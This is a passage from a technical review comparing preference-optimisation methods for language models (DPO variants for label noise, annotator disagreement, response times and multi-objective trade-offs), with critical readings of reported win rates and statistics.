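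Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls to simulate annotators from four countries. MinMax-DPO lowered the largest regret from 3.18 under plain DPO to 1.73, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on simulated personalities. The researchers calculated regret from the implicit rewards of the group models that the method itself trained, so mistakes in those models would also affect the evaluation.

If each person contributes only one comparison, no algorithm can recover the annotator types in general. If half the population has exactly the opposite tastes to the other half, every pair splits 50/50, as it would if nobody had any preference. Asking people to choose the best of three responses distinguishes the two cases. If the responses have rewards of 3, 0 and −3 for one half and the reverse for the other, the two extremes each get about 48% of the votes and the middle response gets 5%, whereas indifferent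 people would give each a third.

Under a linear reward model, asking each person to choose once among three responses is enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, provided the responses are varied enough and there are infinitely many people. In a simulation with three personalities, two of them opposites, switching from pairs to triples raised accuracy from 52% to 58% for one opposite and from 55% to 58% for the other. Accuracy for the third personality fell from 65% to 63%.

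### Response times as a sign of strength

Pooled labels don't show how strong people's preferences are, but the time people take to choose may. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (May 2026) used response times to estimate the average preference without knowing who gave which label.

They rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence for the two options accumulates with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary at +b or −b. The average rate of accumulation is the person's reward difference, so people with stronger preferences tend to decide faster. Without the decision times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. In the example, the people with a difference of +5 would decide about 2.3 times as fast, on average, as those with −1.

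The estimator codes each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time and b, and averages the results. Echenique and colleagues prove that if b is known, this gives the correct average whatever the mix of preferences. They also show how to estimate b from the response times, assuming everyone has the same boundary.

On simulated choices, the error kept shrinking as data accumulated, while the error of a Bradley-Terry fit levelled off. On real data from 98 people choosing between money now and a larger sum later, the estimated direction of the average preference had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley-Terry (1 is a perfect match).

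That is a small gain, and the task was much simpler than comparing two long answers. With long answers, reading speed and text length could affect response time more than strength of preference does. A careful annotator would also have a higher boundary than a hasty one, contrary to the assumption. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but they have not trained a language model with the method, and standard preference datasets don't record response times.

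### When correcting noise erases a minority

For the earlier 70/30 split, standard DPO's best margin is 0.85 in favour of A. With an assumed flip rate of 20%, the rDPO correction implies that A's true support is 83%, which raises the best margin to 1.61. With an assumed rate of 30%, it implies that support for A is unanimous, and the best margin is infinite. That is right if the 30% were labelling errors, but if they were a minority with different values, the correction removes their view from the training target.

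Asking the same annotators the same questions again helps to separate these cases. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two different annotators disagree with how often one annotator contradicts an earlier answer, and show that lasting differences between people account for exactly the gap between the two rates. The table applies this result to the three explanations of the split.

| Cause of the 70/30 split | Two people disagree | One person changes answer | Would abstain if allowed |
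|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers A, 30% accidental flips | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always choose A, 30% always choose B | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always choose A, 60% toss a coin | 42% | 30% | 60% |

Saravanan and colleagues suggest removing noise when there is little lasting disagreement and few people abstain, personalising when disagreement lasts, and asking for more information when many abstain. They tested this rule only on synthetic data.

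Their advice on noise needs a further check. If everyone finds the choice close and picks A 70% of the time, the answers match the first row, but A's true support is 70% and correcting for noise would overstate it. Disagreement that persists when people are asked again may still be error, because someone who misunderstood the instructions will repeat the mistake. People may also remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

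Knowing who gave each label also helps developers tell carelessness from unusual values. A careless annotator's labels are hard to predict, while those of someone with unusual values are consistent with each other. Neither annotator identities nor repeated labels show whether a consistent view is mistaken, so developers have to check the facts or ask annotators for their reasons.

Under the bounds in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, measuring lasting disagreement on a single pair to within 7.5 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 1,600 repeated answers and 6,200 single ones. Averaging over many pairs, each with a few labels, is more practical, but it shows only how much of the disagreement in the whole dataset is lasting.

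Many existing datasets don't record who gave each label. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that this is true of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which had about 115 annotators. PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets designed to include a wider range of people, do collect information about their annotators.

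## How the methods compare with standard pairwise training

Most papers in this field test one new loss on their own choice of data, model and judge, so win rates can't be compared across papers. A few studies have trained several methods on the same data, but the rankings often differ from study to study.

### Noise methods across 57 combinations

*PLC-DPO* reports the broadest comparison, with DPO and six other losses trained on four datasets: UltraFeedback, Nectar-60k, ORPO-mix-40k and HH-Golden, a version of Anthropic's dialogues in which the chosen responses are better. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B, which date from 2023 and 2024. Each model was tested on up to seven benchmarks, for a total of 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The table shows each method's mean win rate against DPO trained on the same data, and its worst single result.

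| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k | All 57 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7% | 74.3% | 50.6% | 50.2% | 60.5% | 41.2% |
| rDPO | 45.4% | 78.9% | 49.2% | 48.1% | 55.5% | 36.9% |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2% | 52.7% | 48.5% | 49.2% | 50.3% | 37.6% |
| RE-PO | 48.0% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 48.8% | 49.2% | 36.5% |
| ROPO | 59.6% | 39.0% | 34.6% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 12.7% |

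The sixth loss, γ-PO, gives each pair its own target margin and averaged 49.7%.

The 57 results come from only ten trained models per method, each tested on several benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. PLC-DPO clearly beat DPO in six of the ten training runs, all six on UltraFeedback or HH-Golden, and was within about three points of a tie in the other four. rDPO ranks second only because of HH-Golden. Without that dataset, its mean falls to 47.1%, below plain DPO, while PLC-DPO's falls to 55.6%.

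ROPO's results vary the most. It nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, but won only 12.7% of comparisons when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on Nectar-60k and tested on prompts from Anthropic's dialogues. ROPO drops a fixed share of pairs as suspect, which should do the most harm when few labels are wrong. Consistent with this, its mean win rate on three benchmarks rose from 25.9% to 56.5% and then 69.3% as the researchers flipped 0%, 20% and 30% of Nectar's labels. PLC-DPO's rose from 50.0% to 56.5% and then 72.3%. The opponent was always DPO trained on the same data, so part of the rise is due to DPO getting worse. A developer who knows the labels are poor could reasonably use either method, but ROPO is riskier when the flip rate is unknown.

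The 57 combinations do not include cDPO. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, with three models and seven benchmarks, cDPO averaged about 46% against DPO and beat it in only three of 21 comparisons.

### A setting that makes the losses look alike

The shared settings are a likely reason that Dr. DPO and RE-PO did no better than DPO. Both methods distinguish pairs only by the size of the margin, and the margins here were probably too small to be much use. Every method used β = 0.01, a tenth of DPO's usual default, so a gap of 20 between two responses' log-ratios gives a margin of only 0.2. At its default setting, Dr. DPO weights a pair with a margin of +0.2 only 1.2 times as heavily as one with a margin of −0.2. With β = 0.1, the same log-ratios would give margins of ±2 and a weight ratio of 7.4. RE-PO's weights also barely vary at margins of around ±0.2.

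PLC-DPO standardises its margins and ROPO filters pairs by rank, so neither depends on β in this way. They were also the only two methods that stood out on UltraFeedback. The comparison therefore supports using relative margins when β is small, but it is weak evidence against Dr. DPO or RE-PO at their intended settings.

### Two losses with the same name

The rDPO in this comparison may not be the robust loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. *PLC-DPO* cites them for robust DPO in its review of earlier work, but its list of baselines credits rDPO to Park and colleagues, whose 2024 method is length-regularised DPO. That method penalises long answers and does not address flipped labels. The paper gives neither an assumed flip rate nor a length penalty for the baseline.

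The 55.5% average is poor evidence for or against the correction that Chowdhury and colleagues derived. The robust loss keeps strengthening the model's preference for the chosen response when labels are correct, which could help on HH-Golden, where that response is usually much better. But with a sensible flip rate, it shouldn't do worse than plain DPO when some labels are wrong. On ORPO-mix-40k with 30% of labels flipped, this baseline won only 41.5% of comparisons with DPO trained on the same labels.

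### Flip rates up to 30%

The researchers also flipped labels in UltraFeedback and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the result. The next table gives win rates on Vicuna, a set of 80 prompts, against DPO trained on the original labels.

| Method | No added flips | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9% | 66.9% | 65.6% | 71.3% | 61.9% |
| ROPO | 58.8% | 55.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% | 56.9% |
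| RE-PO | 61.3% | 46.9% | 48.1% | 40.6% | 38.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 53.1% | 51.3% | 46.3% | 43.1% | 33.8% |
| γ-PO | 52.5% | 51.9% | 48.8% | 43.8% | 31.3% |
| rDPO | 54.4% | 49.4% | 46.9% | 35.0% | 26.9% |

The table has no row for DPO trained on the flipped labels, so it shows how much the noise hurt each method but not whether it would have hurt plain DPO more.

With 80 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is

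√(0.5 × 0.5 / 80) ≈ 0.056

or 5.6 percentage points, which makes a 95% interval about 11 points wide on each side. PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO at a 30% flip rate is five points, or four prompts. Its apparent improvement between 10% and 20% noise is also well within chance. The gaps of 18 points or more between these two methods and the rest at 30% are hard to blame on the choice of prompts.

Results also vary with the random seed used in training. The researchers repeated some runs on clean UltraFeedback with three seeds and compared each model with the DPO model from the first seed. DPO's win rate on Vicuna averaged 41.3%. One of the three DPO models was presumably the reference model compared with itself, which would score 50%, so the other two must have averaged about 37%, some 13 points lower, with only the seed changed.

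Results vary less on the larger benchmarks, where PLC-DPO and ROPO perform similarly. Across three seeds, PLC-DPO averaged 59.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and ROPO 58.1%. On UltraFeedback's 2,000 test prompts, ROPO was ahead, 55.8% to 54.8%. The 57-way average weights an 80-prompt benchmark the same as one with 2,000 prompts.

The results also depend on the judge. The main results use a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Qwen2.5-7B's answers instead, PLC-DPO's win rate on Vicuna dropped from 76.9% to 61.3% and ROPO's from 71.9% to 55.0%. On 200 prompts from AlpacaEval 2, PLC-DPO scored 56.8% and ROPO 56.5%. PLC-DPO still came first under Claude, but its advantage over DPO was much smaller, so the reward model may overstate the gains.

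### Reruns by other groups

Zhu and colleagues retrained many of the same baselines to test their method, PORT. In their paper, rDPO is the loss of Chowdhury and colleagues. They flipped 30% of the labels in AlpacaFarm, trained each method with three seeds, and used a GPT judge to measure these win rates.

| Method | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| IPO | 57.4% | 46.7% |
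| cDPO | 60.5% | 46.9% |
| rDPO | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| Dr. DPO | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| PORT | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Most standard deviations are about one point. On the newer model, Qwen3-4B, cDPO and IPO are indistinguishable from DPO, while rDPO and Dr. DPO clearly outperform it. Dr. DPO's lead contradicts its near-tie in the larger comparison, though the tests differ in data and settings.

A second test by the same group, on Anthropic's dialogues, ranks the methods similarly but adds less evidence than it seems to. Its results for DPO (56.8%) and PORT (67.6%) are identical to the Llama-2 figures in the table. Across all ten methods, the win rate also rises in nearly fixed proportion to a separate safety score, but two outcomes measured separately would normally track each other less closely.

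Without added noise, cDPO may make no difference. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five seeds each, by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DPO scored 49.8% and cDPO 50.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.49). The best variant, ORPO, which needs no reference model, scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, but this did not meet the study's threshold for significance after correction for the number of comparisons. DPO's own score had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between seeds, so a gain of two or three points in a single run could be chance.

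*ADPO* (2025) tested 12 combinations of noise type and severity on synthetic problems, using ten seeds per setting but very small networks. Yes-or-no labels tended to do better than soft labels under severe noise, and training on ranked lists put the most probability on the truly best item in 9 of the 12 combinations. These results favour lists, as the language-model tests did, but they may not carry over to chatbots because the networks were so small and the tasks artificial.

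### Noisy labels on models up to 14 billion parameters

Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, tested label noise that came from a classifier's errors rather than being added deliberately. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, on 500 labelled pairs and used it to label up to 50,000 more. On Anthropic's dialogues, the probe's labels matched the originals only 57–62% of the time. Galatolo and Beloucif compared models trained on the probe's labels with models trained on the original labels, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

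With DPO, the probe-labelled model lost 61% to 67% of these comparisons at every size. Larger models did not withstand the noise any better. Four human annotators judged 250 pairs of responses, and their judgements agreed with the direction of the automated results.

Randomly flipping labels at rate ε multiplies the data needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)². The probe's labels matched the original ones 57–62% of the time, which puts ε between 0.38 and 0.43, so 50,000 probe labels should be about as useful as 1,000 to 2,900 original ones. Galatolo and Beloucif found that DPO on original labels overtook DPO on probe labels somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. A probe's mistakes are not random, so the close match may be partly luck, but it is encouraging for a formula from highly simplified theory.

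They also concluded that IPO is the most robust method, because IPO models trained on probe labels often matched or beat those trained on the original labels. Their control runs suggest another explanation. On Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO did better with random labels than with the probe's labels at all five model sizes, whereas DPO did better with the probe's labels in nine of those ten settings. If better labels don't improve a model, worse labels can't do it much harm, so the method will look robust whatever its merits. IPO's failure to benefit from better labels seems more likely to come from a fault in its training settings than from a flaw in the loss itself.

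Label smoothing (cDPO) raised DPO's combined share of wins and ties from 37% to 67.2% at an assumed flip rate of 0.4. Most of the increase came from ties, which rose from 20% to 42.6%, while wins rose from 17% to 24.6%. At that flip rate, cDPO's target margin is only 0.41, so the smoothed model probably stayed close to its starting point, which avoids damage but gives up much of the benefit of training. This test used only the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B.

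IPO's stability is easier to see in the margins. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports results from training on maths and programming problems. On the MATH dataset, flipping 10% of labels cut DPO's final margin from 465 to 44, while IPO's rose from 0.4 to 1.4. DPO's best margin is infinite when one answer is plainly right, and flipped labels should shrink it, so the drop isn't necessarily the degradation the paper describes. The same flips only move IPO's best margin from 0.5 to 0.4. The size of the margin alone doesn't show which model solves more problems.

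### Why one number can't rank fronts

With several preference dimensions, each method produces a set of trade-offs, called a Pareto front, instead of a single score. If one method's front lies outside another's everywhere, that method ranks higher. If the fronts cross or cover different ranges, the ranking depends on the metric used to compare them.

A common measure is hypervolume, the area between the front and a chosen reference point, but the choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. Suppose method A can produce a model that scores (5, 1) on helpfulness and harmlessness or one that scores (1, 5), and method B always produces (3.2, 3.2). With the reference point at (0, 0), A covers an area of 9 and B covers 10.2, so B scores higher. With the reference point at (−1, −1), the areas are 20 and 17.6, so A scores higher.

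A's weighted score averages 4.1 across 11 evenly spaced weightings, compared with 3.2 for B. A's lowest score at any of these weightings is 3.0, while B's is 3.2. A suits a developer who needs specialised models, and B suits one who needs a single balanced model.

Lee and colleagues report hypervolume, the average weighted reward, the lowest weighted reward, and a "preference gap". The last two both reflect how a method performs on the weighting where it does worst. Over five seeds, MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of dimensions they measured, but the highest average weighted reward on only two. The third pair was summary quality and faithfulness, whose reward models were nearly independent, so there was little trade-off between them.

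Hypervolume also depends on the number of points on the front. Adding a point can never reduce it, so a method that takes preference weights as input and is tested at 11 weightings has an advantage over one with six separately trained models.

### Fronts against loss weighting and merged labels

In the most useful recent test, Chen and colleagues compared loss weighting with AMoPO and their own method, RACO, at five weightings. They tested the trade-off between quality and conciseness, and also the one between summary quality and faithfulness to the source, using 2,000 Reddit posts and two judge models. RACO had the better Pareto front on Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, with the largest gaps at the most uneven weightings.

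RACO's safety results are less certain. The win rates, judged by GPT-5.1, are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests 83 prompts with ties counted as half a win. With that many prompts, the standard error is about 5.5 points, so a win rate between roughly 39% and 61% is compatible with no difference between the methods. RACO's apparent losses, such as 43.4%, fall inside that range, but its best results, such as 78.9%, lie well outside it. The overall pattern favours RACO, though it is weak evidence about any particular model and weighting.

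There is less evidence against merged-label DPO, the simplest approach. The RACO test doesn't include it, and the five baselines in the MAESTRO test are all based on reinforcement learning, model averaging or supervised training. The nearest comparison is Huang and colleagues' 2026 test on Llama 3, in which MODPO scored higher on both dimensions than DPO trained on mixed data, but mixing separately labelled datasets is closer to loss weighting than to merging several scores into one label. A developer with ratings on several dimensions therefore has better evidence for choosing RACO over loss weighting than for choosing either over a merged label.

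Data preparation can change a Pareto front as much as a change of method can, so two papers that use the same method with different limits on the length of training examples could report quite different fronts. Tsoi and Dönmez trained MODPO with limits of 512 and 2,048 tokens, and the shorter limit discarded many more pairs. On HelpSteer, the gains in helpfulness and correctness were weaker and less consistent with the shorter limit. On UltraFeedback, the longer limit led to longer responses, which tended to score lower in that dataset. ArmoRM, which scored the responses, was trained on data that included both datasets.

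### Data, models, tuning and compute

The next table compares what each method needs beyond an ordinary DPO run.

| Method | Preference data | Added models | Settings to choose | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO, rDPO | One label per pair | None | Flip rate ε | Same as DPO |
| Dr. DPO | One label per pair | None | β′ | About the same |
| RE-PO | One label per pair; annotator identities help | None | Starting reliability, update speed | About the same |
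| PLC-DPO | One label per pair | None | Six, with defaults | About the same |
| ROPO | One label per pair | None | α, share of pairs to drop | Extra sampling and filtering rounds |
| PerpCorrect | One label per pair, plus about 50 clean pairs | A surrogate | Growth of the training set | Repeated surrogate training |
| Loss weighting | Labels for every dimension | None | Objective weights | One run per weighting |
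| DPO soups | Labels for every dimension | None | Weights, after training | One run per dimension |
| MODPO | Labels for one dimension | A reward model for each other dimension | Objective weights | One run per weighting, plus reward models |
| RACO | Labels for every dimension | None | Weights, c | One run per weighting, with a gradient for each dimension |
| MAESTRO | Prompts only | A reward model for each dimension | Bounds and learning rates | One reinforcement learning run for all weightings |

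Methods that only reuse the margin add almost no time to a training step. On eight B200 GPUs, 110 steps took 377 seconds with PLC-DPO and 378 with DPO. Tuning adds more compute, because each value tried requires another full run. Chowdhury and colleagues tried four flip rates for rDPO, so it took about four times as much compute as DPO, even though its correction adds almost none to each step.

PLC-DPO has more settings than RACO but seems less sensitive to them. Its researchers varied one setting at a time, and all 24 versions beat DPO, with average win rates from 52.9% to 64.4%. The default scored 58.3%, so they had not simply picked the version that scored best. RACO needed different values of c for different models: 0.4 for the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, 0.7 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model and 0.8 for the base models.

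With several dimensions, the number of weightings usually determines how much compute is needed. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, other single-model methods did not necessarily save compute. Rewards-in-Context took 20.1 GPU hours and Panacea, which builds the weights into a model's adapter layers, took 20.4. Both needed slightly more GPU hours than averaging two separately trained models and more than twice as many as MAESTRO.

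### Libraries and practical advice

Developers can try the robust loss or IPO in Hugging Face's TRL library by changing a single setting. PLC-DPO and RACO are available as research code, and Chen and colleagues have also released the trained models they judged safe to share.

For data with 15% label noise, Roitman recommends the robust loss (rDPO) with ε = 0.15 if the rate is known and IPO if it isn't. The first recommendation has better evidence. When Zhu and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, rDPO beat DPO by four to five points and IPO by about as much, while IPO beat DPO by less than one point. IPO's bounded target limits the damage from any one label, but that hasn't reliably produced better responses.

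Roitman's third option is TR-DPO, which keeps updating the reference model during training so that the model might recover from early mistakes. This also keeps the model less close to its starting point, and a wrong preference learned early could become part of the new reference. The guide also suggests cleaning the data by discarding pairs that a reward model ranks differently from the label, relabelling the most uncertain pairs, or removing pairs with less than 70% agreement between annotators. Filtering by agreement removes careless labels, but also pairs on which careful annotators had different preferences.
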